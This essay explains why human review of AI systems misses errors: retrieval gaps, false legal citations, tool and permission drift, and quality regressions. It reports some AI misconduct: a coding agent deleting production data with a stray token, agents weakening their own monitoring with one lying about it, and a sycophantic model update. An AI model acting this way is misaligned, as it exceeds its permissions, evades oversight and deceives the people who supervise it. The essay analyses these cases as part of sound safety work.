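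The search can miss a decisive document because nobody added it to the index, because the query used the wrong words, or because the document ranked sixth and the system took only five. It can return an irrelevant passage instead, or an old version of the right document. Last year's refund policy probably uses nearly the same wording as this year's, so a ranking by similarity gives both nearly the same score, and the system may return either unless it filters by date. A current, relevant passage can still contain an error, such as a typo that turns 30 days into 60. Even when the retrieved passages are all good, the model can cite one that doesn't support its claim.

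The faults are harder to see when an agent searches several times, because each result shapes the next query. Suppose the refund assistant first looks up where the customer lives, gets the wrong country, and then retrieves that country's policy. The clerk sees a genuine, current policy that supports the proposal. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) plant a fault in one search and let the agent continue. Sometimes a later search repairs the damage, and sometimes the fault surfaces only in the final answer. Even diagnostic tools that had the right answer often couldn't identify which search they had tampered with.

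### False citations with a lawyer's signature

Incorrect citations should be the easiest of these faults to catch, because the reviewer can check the source. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States, missed some in an emergency motion it filed in a New York bankruptcy court on 9 April 2026. On 18 April a senior partner, Andrew Dietderich, wrote to the judge that the motion contained inaccurate citations and other errors, including AI hallucinations. The firm's letter included a schedule correcting each one (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026).

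Opposing lawyers, not the firm, found the errors, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026). They told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that didn't exist.

These errors take different amounts of work to catch. Anyone with a legal database can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist. Finding a misquotation means opening the source and comparing the words. Someone has to read and understand a real case to find that it doesn't support the argument. A reviewer who only confirms that every case exists would catch invented cases but miss the other errors. Better retrieval may shift the errors towards those that are harder to catch, since a model with real cases in its context is less likely to invent one but can still misread them.

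The firm's policies required lawyers to verify AI-generated material, and Dietderich admitted that the lawyers hadn't followed those policies. Mukunda (2026) notes in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*, an opinion column, that a secondary review also failed. The published accounts don't show whether the second reviewers opened the sources, so it isn't clear that they rubber-stamped the motion. They may have assumed that the lawyers who drafted it had already checked its citations. The opposing lawyers had no reason to assume this and stood to benefit from finding a mistake.

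Sometimes the person who signs a document has hardly any time to check it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

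Mukunda mentions a database of similar incidents that grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Many involve small practices or people representing themselves. The growth doesn't measure an error rate, because it partly reflects more people using AI to write filings and closer checking by courts and opponents. The database also includes only false citations that somebody has noticed.

### What the retrieved passages can't show

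Opening the cited sources would have exposed the errors in the bankruptcy motion. The same method doesn't work for a document that the search failed to return, and two standard measures of retrieval help explain why. Both look at the top k results, where k is the number of documents the system selects:

recall at k = relevant documents in the top k ÷ all relevant documents that exist

precision at k = relevant documents in the top k ÷ k

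Suppose four documents are relevant to the kettle refund: the order record, the current policy, the courier's delivery report and a note that a colleague already refunded the customer by phone. The system selects five documents, made up of the first three of these and two about other products. Recall at 5 is 3/4, or 75%, and precision at 5 is 3/5, or 60%. If the phone note ranked eighth, selecting ten documents would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 4/10, or 40%. The clerk would also have twice as many documents to read in the same 29 seconds.

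A system can have a good recall score and still miss a crucial document. Recall counts all relevant documents equally, so a system that missed the courier's report would also score 75%, though it would probably have made the right decision. High average recall can also obscure how often the selection is incomplete. If each of the four documents has a 95% chance of being selected, independently of the others, average recall is 95%, but all four are selected in only 81% of cases.

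The clerk can work out precision by reading the five documents on the screen and counting the useful ones. Nobody can work out recall that way, because it also depends on useful documents that aren't on the screen. A reviewer who sees only the retrieved passages can check whether they support the answer, but not whether a decisive document is missing.

Checking more carefully doesn't help when the search has missed a record. Two customers might make the same complaint about the same kettle when one of them has already had a refund by phone. If the search misses the phone note, the clerk sees two screens that differ only in the customer's name and has no basis for treating them differently. The clerk will therefore refuse the wrong refund about as often as the correct one. If they wrongly refuse 2% of correct refunds with a screen like this, they will catch only about 2% of the refunds that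 are wrong because of a missing note.

Suppose 5 of the shop's 20 wrong refunds a day come from a missing document, and the clerk catches 80% of the other 15. The clerk then stops 12 of those and on average 0.1 of the 5, so the overall catch rate is about 60%. Catching all of the other 15 would raise it to only about 75%. A manager who saw the 60% might send the clerk to attention training, which could at best help the clerk catch the 3 missed errors a day that were visible on the screen.

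Clerks sometimes notice that something is missing. One may remember taking the phone call, or see that the policy refers to a list of exceptions that isn't there. The display can make such gaps easier to spot by listing which sources the system searched, how recent each one is and how many results it left out. A clerk who sees "Phone log: not searched" can check the log, but might otherwise assume that five passages with citations were complete.

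### Searching again, separately

The stronger remedy is for the reviewer to run their own search, and to search differently from the system, because typing the same words into the same index will mostly return the same passages. In the kettle example, the clerk could look up the customer's name in the payment ledger. If searches like this find the missing document 70% of the time, the clerk stops an average of 3.5 of the 5 hidden errors a day, compared with almost none before.

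At two minutes a case, running the search on all 1,000 refunds would take 33 hours a day, or the full shifts of more than four clerks. The shop would have to reserve the search for large refunds, or for a random sample to measure how often the assistant's search misses something. A sample of 50 cases takes the clerk an hour and 40 minutes. But if missing documents cause only 5 wrong refunds in 1,000, a sample of 50 will contain such a refund on about one day in five, so the shop would need weeks of samples for a useful estimate.

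Once the shop knows what information tends to be missing, it can often have software look for it. For example, a program can catch duplicate refunds by looking up every order number in the payment ledger just before the money goes out. This combines the fresh check with a second source, and it would have found the phone refund that the version number check missed. It makes sense to have a person search when nobody yet knows which source to connect, as with the analyst's note about Minab.

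## Changes to tools and permissions after approval

Even if the clerk sees every relevant record and none of them changes, a correct approval can still produce a wrong payment, because the payment tool may have changed since someone decided that the assistant could use it.

The refund desk relies on two approvals. The clerk approves each payment, and the manager approved the tool itself months earlier, in March, after a round of tests. The manager's approval covered what the tool, "issue refund", did at the time and what it had permission to do. The tool took an order number and an amount, rejected anything above $100, and paid in dollars. It ran under an account that could only return money to the card the customer had paid with.

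By September, one engineer has raised the limit to $5,000 to handle bulk orders. Another has added a currency field for customers abroad. A third has given the account access to customers' stored cards, so that the shop can charge for a replacement when a customer doesn't return the broken item. The tool still has the same name, and the settings page still lists it as approved. But a misread amount that could have cost the shop $100 in March can now cost $5,000, and the assistant could also charge customers by mistake, which the manager never considered. The standing allow-rules that Claude Code users write can go out of date in the same way.

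*Loop Engineering* (2026), a design for managing coding agents, treats each approval as a receipt that can be used only once. The receipt records the approver, action, target, version, scope and time. It is valid only if the approver had the right to approve, the target and version haven't changed, the action falls within the scope, and the receipt hasn't been used or expired. If a developer approves a code change and a colleague then edits the code, the approval lapses, even though the request looks the same. Permission to run something in a test environment doesn't extend to the live system.

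Three things can change after an approval, and they tend to cause different kinds of trouble:

| What changes | At the refund desk | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Interface: the tool's name, description or input format | The tool now requires a currency | The assistant's call fails with an error |
| Effects: what the same call does | A blank currency now means the customer's local currency | The payment goes out in the wrong currency |
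| Authority: what the account running the tool may do | The account can now charge stored cards | Nothing, until a mistaken call uses the new power |

### Interface drift

A language model's only information about a tool is the text it is given, so changing that text can lead to errors even if the tool works exactly as before. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) measured the effects of such changes, called interface drift, in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, mainly on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They used 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, where the details for a tool call are scattered through a group conversation, and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where each task is a single request. They renamed input fields, added outdated examples to descriptions, and added distractor tools whose descriptions overlapped with the right tool's.

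On the conversations, all the changes together lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 71.3%. A distractor tool alone lowered it by 4.7 points, changes to descriptions by 1.3 and changes to input fields by 0.7. The last two drops are four and two tasks out of 300 and may be mostly noise, because the model's score on the unchanged tools varied by three tasks between runs.

The distractor result also covers only the change from having no choice of tool to choosing between two, because every conversation task originally came with just one. Adding a thirty-first tool to a system that already has 30 might reduce performance by less or by more.

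Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested a repair. A program checked each call against the tool's current format and, if the call was invalid, sent the errors back to the model and prompted it for a new call. This raised accuracy on the changed tools from 71.7% to 81.3% on the conversations and from 58.0% to 80.5% on the single requests, where the changes had been more severe. It recovered 19 of 22 answers lost to drift in the first set and 33 of 45 in the second. Prompting again without naming the errors raised accuracy by only one or two points. The repair also fixed 22 answers that the model had got wrong with the original tools, so some of the improvement was unrelated to drift. The repair used 33% more tokens on the conversations and 47% more on the single requests.

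The repair worked because most failures caused by interface drift are visible. Of the 67 answers the model lost to drift, 65 were invalid or incomplete calls. At the refund desk, such a call would produce an error message and no payment, which is annoying but safe.

Results on other models varied. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model from 2024, fell only from 86.5% to 84.0%, and today's best models may lose even less. Llama-4-Scout often left out the tool's name, and the repair recovered 1 of its 11 lost answers. The researchers invented the changes, though 9 of the 11 real changelog entries they checked from Notion and Stripe were similar.

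### The same call with a different effect

A change in what a tool does is more dangerous than one that breaks the call, because the call still works. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which the model writes a call and a separate server carries it out. The call contains the tool's name and inputs but doesn't identify the version of the tool described to the model.

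Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found an example in the software that connects agents to GitHub, where programmers store code. If a call to create a repository omits the privacy field, version 1.4 of the server creates a private repository and version 1.3 creates a public one. Suppose an agent needs to create a private repository and, having read the description for version 1.4, correctly omits the field. While the call waits for approval, an engineer rolls the server back to version 1.3. The reviewer then approves the valid, unaltered call, and the server creates a public repository.

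Kim and Kang reproduced the reversal with the real releases, recording the requests locally to avoid publishing anything. They also had a hosted OpenAI model write calls to a made-up tool, then changed the tool's default while the calls waited for permission. All 12 calls had the new effect.

One simple precaution is to state every important value explicitly in the call. When a call specified a private repository, both versions created one. The shop could likewise make the assistant always state the currency, which would then also appear on the clerk's screen. This fails if the version that runs the call ignores the field, as an older Azure tool in the study did with a setting for public network access.

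Comparing tool descriptions doesn't always reveal a change in what a tool does. One release of DBHub, a database tool, carried out a call in read-only mode and changed the database. A later release blocked the same call, although both releases gave the model the same relevant description.

The escaped-error formula leaves out faults that arise after approval, so a shop could measure e, q and h perfectly and still not know that it was paying some customers in the wrong currency.

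### Repairs that pass their checks

When a tool or programming language changes, an AI may now adapt the code that depends on it, and a person approves the repair once the tests pass. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied how often wrong repairs pass that check, using 60 documented changes in Python, the JavaScript runtime Node.js and the database SQLite. In one of them, Python's function for adding up numbers became more accurate, so its totals no longer matched those already stored in a ledger. The new code ran without an error, but a business that needed to reconcile the two totals could not.

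For each task, the researchers built a set of possible repairs, ran every one on the new version and compared the results with requirements that the check didn't include. A check on typical inputs passed 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, chosen by reading the release note, cut this to 6.5%. Both versions of the check rejected 1% of the correct repairs.

The researchers wrote both the unusual inputs and the hidden tests, so knowing the tests might have helped them choose the inputs. But a language model that saw only the release note and the visible requirements did nearly as well, at 7.0%, when it wrote up to three inputs per task. The percentages also depend on which repairs are included. With a larger set of repairs, 27.8% of the wrong ones passed on the typical inputs. When the researchers added wrong repairs that behaved correctly on typical inputs, 16.8% of those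 still passed on the unusual input.

The models' own tests were less useful. In 456 attempts with the first menu, Qwen3-8B chose 98 wrong repairs that passed on the typical inputs. Adding tests the model wrote reduced this to 80, and adding the researchers' input reduced it to 24.

In another experiment, the models wrote whole programs instead of choosing from a menu. Some wrong programs ran without an error. The unusual input cut the share of these that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for the open model gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, so its figures are rough, but they suggest that a better model can make fewer errors while the remaining ones are harder to catch.

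The method takes little enough work for the refund shop to use. If the release note lists a new rule for blank currencies, someone should test a refund with a blank currency to a customer abroad. A hundred more refunds in dollars would not test that rule. But the method depends on release notes, and the services behind a tool can change without one.

*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a change of tools at Amazon, in an agent that diagnoses alarms on a warehouse's loading dock. The agent originally wrote new code for each alarm, and the team replaced most of that code with fixed, versioned tools. One data field had a different type in the offline system than in production. Nobody had noticed because the agent had been writing code that worked around the difference. The fixed tool stopped with the same error every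 time, which showed the team where the problem was.

Two other faults produced no error. One data source counted every event to date, but the written procedure referred only to events that were still active. The tool passed its offline tests, then gave suspiciously many positive results in production. Another source switched from percentages to decimals, so 75 became 0.75. After that change, an alarm set to go off above 50 would never go off. An AI monitor that reads the tools' logs in batches flagged both faults, the second because the values had shifted. The same switch in a payment tool could do a lot of damage before anyone read the logs.

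### What the tool's account may do

A tool can become more dangerous even if its interface and effects stay the same, because its account or access key gains new permissions. Sometimes the dangerous permissions were there from the start, but nobody knew about them.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, publicly described such a case. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but the hosting company, Railway, had given it authority over everything, including the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway kept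 in the same volume. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

When asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test copy. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The agent's excess authority is easier to establish, and it made a wrong guess disastrous. Crane had approved a token for web domains and says Railway gave no warning that the token could do more.

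The best-known dispute over excess authority concerns Amazon's outage of December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times report. In it, four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool, chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that Amazon gave Kiro the same permissions as the engineer using it, and that nobody else had to approve the change, though such changes normally need a second approval.

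Amazon blames a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account) and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

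The two accounts are compatible. The role allowed the agent to delete the environment, and the agent, if the newspaper's sources are right, selected that action. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that a person would have. Amazon also says that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. If so, someone either approved the deletion or had let the agent run without asking, but it isn't clear from the published accounts which happened. A narrower role would have prevented the deletion in either case.

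An agent can also misjudge how much permission it has. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents weakened internal monitoring meant to detect misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One later falsely told its user that it had not weakened them.

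OpenAI suggests that this may have been "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to finish its task, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the company is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. Two incidents are too few to show whether they do. Either way, the agent treated a person's approval of a routine task as covering something that person would have refused. A more carefully worded instruction might help, but it's safer if the agent's account can't change the monitoring.

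### Defences and their costs

The shop can pin the payment tool so that the assistant keeps using the exact version the manager approved until someone decides to change it. Pinning also keeps any faults in that version. In the DBHub example, the older release was the one that changed a database it should only have read. Pinning freezes only the software that the shop runs itself, so if the payment provider changes its servers, a pinned tool can send the same request and get a different result.

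Pinning can also stop harmless work. Kim and Kang tested six calls that were waiting when their version of the GitHub tool became unavailable. Under the replacement version, three would still create private repositories and three would create public ones. Exact pinning blocked all six calls, while approving the replacement for every call let all six through. Kim and Kang's system checked what each call would do under the new version, completed the three that would create private repositories and blocked the others.

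Six calls are only a demonstration, and checking effects this way takes work because the researchers had to write and review a separate profile of the relevant code for each of four tools. The profiles worked unchanged on 29 of 32 official releases. The system sent the other three to a person because the code no longer had the expected structure. The researchers had picked releases around known changes, so this result doesn't predict how well the method would handle an ordinary year of updates.

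Comparing permissions is much easier. A program can compare what the tool's account could do at the last approval with what it can do now, and show the manager only the additions. In September the manager would see two lines, "refunds up to $5,000" and "charge stored cards", and would be unlikely to miss either. The shop would still need the test refund to catch the new meaning of a blank currency, because that change didn't affect permissions. Somebody may also tamper with a tool, so the shop should confirm who published an update before installing it.

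If the shop asks for a new approval after every release, the manager will soon approve by habit. It makes more sense to ask only when the shop detects a change in a limit, a permission or the result of a test payment.

A change can also affect refunds that have been approved but not yet paid. Suppose 500 are waiting when the new version goes live, and 20 of them are for customers abroad and have a blank currency field. If the shop cancels every approval, the clerk has to review all 500 again, which takes four hours at 29 seconds each, and will probably skim refunds they have already approved once. Reviewing only the 20 takes about ten minutes, but someone first has to work out which refunds the change affects. The shop could instead keep the old version running until it has paid all 500, but it would have to maintain two versions in the meantime.

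Narrow credentials limit the damage even when nobody notices the change, but how much depends on the type of limit. Suppose a shop pays 1,000 refunds a day averaging $60, and a fault makes the tool pay each one twice. With no limit, the shop loses $60,000 a day. A daily cap of $80,000 stops the payments after about 667 refunds, when the shop has lost $40,000 and a third of that day's customers are still waiting for their refunds. If the account can never refund more than the customer paid for an order, the second payment fails whenever the first was a full refund.

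Such a limit stops only overpayments. If the tool starts reading dollars as cents, the customer will still get 60 cents for the kettle. Underpaid customers complain, though, which can bring the error to light.

Narrow credentials also take effort to maintain. The shop needs one account for refunds and another for charging stored cards, and the assistant should have its own accounts instead of borrowing an engineer's. Each legitimate case outside the limits needs an exception, and a busy engineer may widen the permission for everyone rather than handle exceptions one by one. Some services don't offer narrow enough permissions.

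Expiry helps with forgotten credentials. If Crane's token had expired after an hour, it might well have been useless by the time the agent found it, though expiry wouldn't have slowed the nine-second deletion at PocketOS once it began. But work stops when a credential expires at a bad moment, so many systems renew credentials automatically. Unless someone checks the permissions at renewal, the new credential has the same excess permissions as the old one.

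## Why systems that passed their tests get worse in production

The manager approved the payment tool in March based on a round of tests. Suppose the shop ran 300 test refunds and none went to the wrong account. A tool that misdirects 0.5% of refunds would have a 22% chance of passing that test, because 0.995³⁰⁰ is about 0.22. In production, at 1,000 refunds a day, it would misdirect about 5 a day.

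The 95% upper bound expresses what a clean result can't rule out. It is the failure rate p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1%

At 1,000 refunds a day, that is 10 misdirected each day. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 clean tests can't show it. The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests, so the shop would need about 3,000 clean tests to lower the bound to one misdirected refund a day, and about 90,000 to lower it to one a month.

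Even the 1% is too optimistic if the shop keeps adjusting and retesting the tool until it makes no errors in a test. If five successive versions each misdirect 0.5% of refunds, there is a 72% chance that at least one passes.

The calculation also assumes that the test refunds resemble real ones and that the system doesn't change after the test. The first assumption is less safe for agents, because they can take different steps each time they do the same task. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for managing AI agents at banks, points out that a single round of tests covers only the steps the agent happened to take.

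### A poor test or a changed system

Some systems do badly in production because their tests never represented the work. A sepsis prediction model sold by the medical records company Epic seems to be an example. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) says the model's developer reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. When outside researchers evaluated the model on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUC was 0.63. The scores could differ that much even if nothing had changed between the two evaluations.

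Other systems pass a fair test and get worse later. This is production drift, a change in a deployed system's behaviour or results after it passed its tests. Rerunning the original test helps separate the two problems. If the system now fails, something in it has changed. If it still passes while customers complain, the test doesn't cover the problem, perhaps because the customers' requests have changed.

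### What changes after the test

New kinds of requests are the simplest source of drift. The shop tested its assistant in March, when most people wanted refunds for things they had bought themselves. In January, many requests come from people who received the kettle as a present, so the name on the request doesn't match the name on the order. The assistant may handle these badly even though nobody has changed it.

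The model can also change without the shop's knowledge. Most companies reach a language model through an API, a web address their software sends requests to, and the provider can replace what runs behind it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 such addresses every hour for more than four months (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). They sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its most likely first words. Those probabilities vary from one request to the next, so they compared averages over time. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 addresses.

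The researchers had no confirmation from the providers, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. A shift it detects may not affect anyone's refund. But the method costs about 14 cents a year per address, so a company could easily use it to decide when to rerun its own tests. Only 23% of the addresses the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many models, return the probabilities the method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text. It looks for inputs for which the model's top outputs are almost equally likely, because a tiny change to the model can then change the answer.

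An update can do harm even when the new model is better on average. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips, which are questions that an old version got right and its successor gets wrong. In five updates of small open models, the old version solved 43 to 125 of the 164 problems in a standard programming test, and the new one failed 10 to 17 of those. No single warning sign was best at identifying the flips across all tasks. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while measures of how far the two versions' word probabilities differed helped more often on harder maths and code. Most hosted models don't expose the data needed to calculate these signals.

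Negative flips are a particular problem for a reviewer who has learned where the old model goes wrong. Suppose an update fixes 15 of the refund assistant's 20 daily errors but introduces 10 new ones, so the error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. If the clerk still catches 80% of the 5 familiar errors but only 30% of the 10 unfamiliar ones, 8 wrong refunds go out each day, up from 4 before the update.

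Companies also change the system themselves by editing prompts and settings. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with altered standing instructions. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. Most edits are more ordinary, such as a new line asking for shorter answers. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in companies, rates updates that change both the model and the prompt as the riskiest kind. If results get worse, nobody can tell which change is responsible, so the guide recommends testing each alone before testing them together.

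Finally, a system can learn from its own approved mistakes. Suppose the refund shop stores each approved refund as a precedent for the assistant to retrieve. With 4 escaped errors a day, it adds about 120 wrong precedents a month. These are only 0.4% of the total, but they are mostly the kinds of errors that the clerk misses, because the clerk has already removed the ones that are easy to spot. If the assistant copies them, it will make more of these errors, and the clerk will catch a smaller share of the assistant's errors overall.

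### Are reviewers more attentive in a pilot?

The reviewer could also catch fewer errors after the tests. People in a pilot know that managers are watching. Their queue is usually short, and some volunteered because the project interests them. A year later, reviewing may be one chore among many. If the clerk caught 80% of errors in the pilot and catches 50% now, 10 wrong refunds go out each day instead of 4. Rerunning the assistant's tests wouldn't detect this decline, because the assistant hasn't changed.

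There is little evidence that this happens. Experienced Claude Code users give the agent more freedom than new users do, and Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but neither finding comes from following the same reviewers from a pilot into routine work. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracked four hospital AI systems for 18 to 24 months but did not measure how clinicians' trust in them or reliance on them changed. Reviewers might even improve as they learn a system's weak points, like the programmers in the silent-defect study, who improved after feedback. A shop can find out only by measuring its own clerk's performance both in the pilot and months later.

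### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

Providers seldom explain why a model got worse, but Anthropic has twice done so in detail. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025. None was a deliberate change to a model.

The first began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers made it more frequent. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user who reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again, so one user could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing.

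The second fault came from a wrong setting on 25 August. It occasionally caused the model to produce output that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious errors in code.

The third involved the step that chooses each next word from the most probable candidates. To save time, the servers used an approximate search for those candidates, and a bug sometimes made the search drop the most probable word. A workaround from December 2024 had masked the bug until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next.

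Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, and released changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these checks weren't enough. The model often recovered from isolated mistakes, so it could still reach the right final answer. The evaluations were noisy. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

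A benchmark could have revealed little in the first weeks. Suppose a model normally scores 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the score by only about 0.6 points, because the model would have answered a fifth of those questions wrong anyway. Chance alone moves such a score by about 1.3 points. A test that didn't pass through the faulty routing wouldn't have shown any drop from the fault.

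Users noticed the problem first and began complaining in early August. Their complaints looked like the usual ones until late in the month, when they became more frequent and Anthropic opened an investigation. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, users again noticed problems before tests detected them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The model behind the API was unaffected, so a company that tested only the model would have found nothing wrong.

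On 4 March Anthropic lowered the program's default reasoning level from high to medium because long pauses made it seem frozen. The company's tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence, but it judged the greater speed worth it. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Better testing might not have helped, since the company already had the relevant result and weighed it wrongly.

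The second change, on 26 March, was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later step. The agent kept working, but increasingly without the reasoning behind its actions, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. The bug had got through several human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

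The code reviewers may have lacked the context to see the fault, which lay where three parts of the software met. Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty change along with all the related code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, which was already known, so it is weak evidence of how many others either model would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

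The third change added one line to the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request. From 16 April, the line limited the agent to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the line on 20 April.

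*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints in Fortune on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its explanation. By 14 April, the company had fixed the first two problems, and the third had not begun. Because the changes affected different users at different times, they looked like a vague general decline.

Both post-mortems are the company's own accounts, and outsiders can't check whether the lists are complete. But they are unusually specific and not flattering. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the same version as the public.

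### OpenAI's flattering update

A GPT-4o update in April 2025 was already flawed when OpenAI released it. The company finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the update had made the model too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

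OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update did well on the company's standard tests and that the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the good results despite the testers' concerns, a decision it now calls wrong.

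The users' approval was a poor check because people tend to like flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

The refund shop would make a similar mistake if it chose between two versions of its assistant by how often the clerk approves their proposals. It could pick the more persuasive version even if more of that version's proposals are wrong.

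OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment. It's unclear how much weight that judgment deserves, because the company doesn't report how often testers have had misgivings about a model that turned out fine. If testers have misgivings about every release, acting on them each time would stop all updates. The shop could check how reliable its own testers' misgivings are by having them write down specific concerns before a release and seeing later which ones came true.

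### How clinical prediction models decay

The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI lasted days or weeks. Hospitals provide longer records, because some use the same prediction model for years and eventually learn what happened to the patients. Researchers judge these models on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination, measured by AUC, is how well a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the outcome.

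Kopanitsa compared four systems in one large healthcare organisation before and after deployment. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during the study. The calibration slope, one measure of calibration, is 1 when predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

| What the system predicts | AUC before use | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later | Slope before use | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
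|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: a diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: a bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration was clearly worse within six months, while discrimination had hardly moved. A hospital that monitored only AUC would have noticed the problem late. System D is partly an exception, since its discrimination fell early and ended up further down than any other system's.

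The same thing could make the refund shop's escalation rule less effective. Suppose the assistant estimates the chance that each proposal is wrong, and the shop escalates anything above 2%. If every refund becomes three times as likely to be wrong as the assistant estimates, the ranking stays the same and so does the AUC. But the rule still sends the clerk the same refunds, so three times as many wrong ones go out without review.

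Calibration fell most where more of the models' input data was missing or late, and the decline had little connection with changes in patients' demographics. In systems A and B, the missing data was mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and notes that staff had not yet completed. These are associations in four anonymous systems, so they don't prove that missing data caused the decline. Part of the early drop may also have appeared because the original tests overstated calibration, though that makes it harder to explain the further decline after six months.

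Judging a model by outcomes gets harder once people act on its predictions. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the record shows a high predicted risk and no bad outcome, so a useful warning looks like an error. Kopanitsa raises this problem, but the study can't correct for it.

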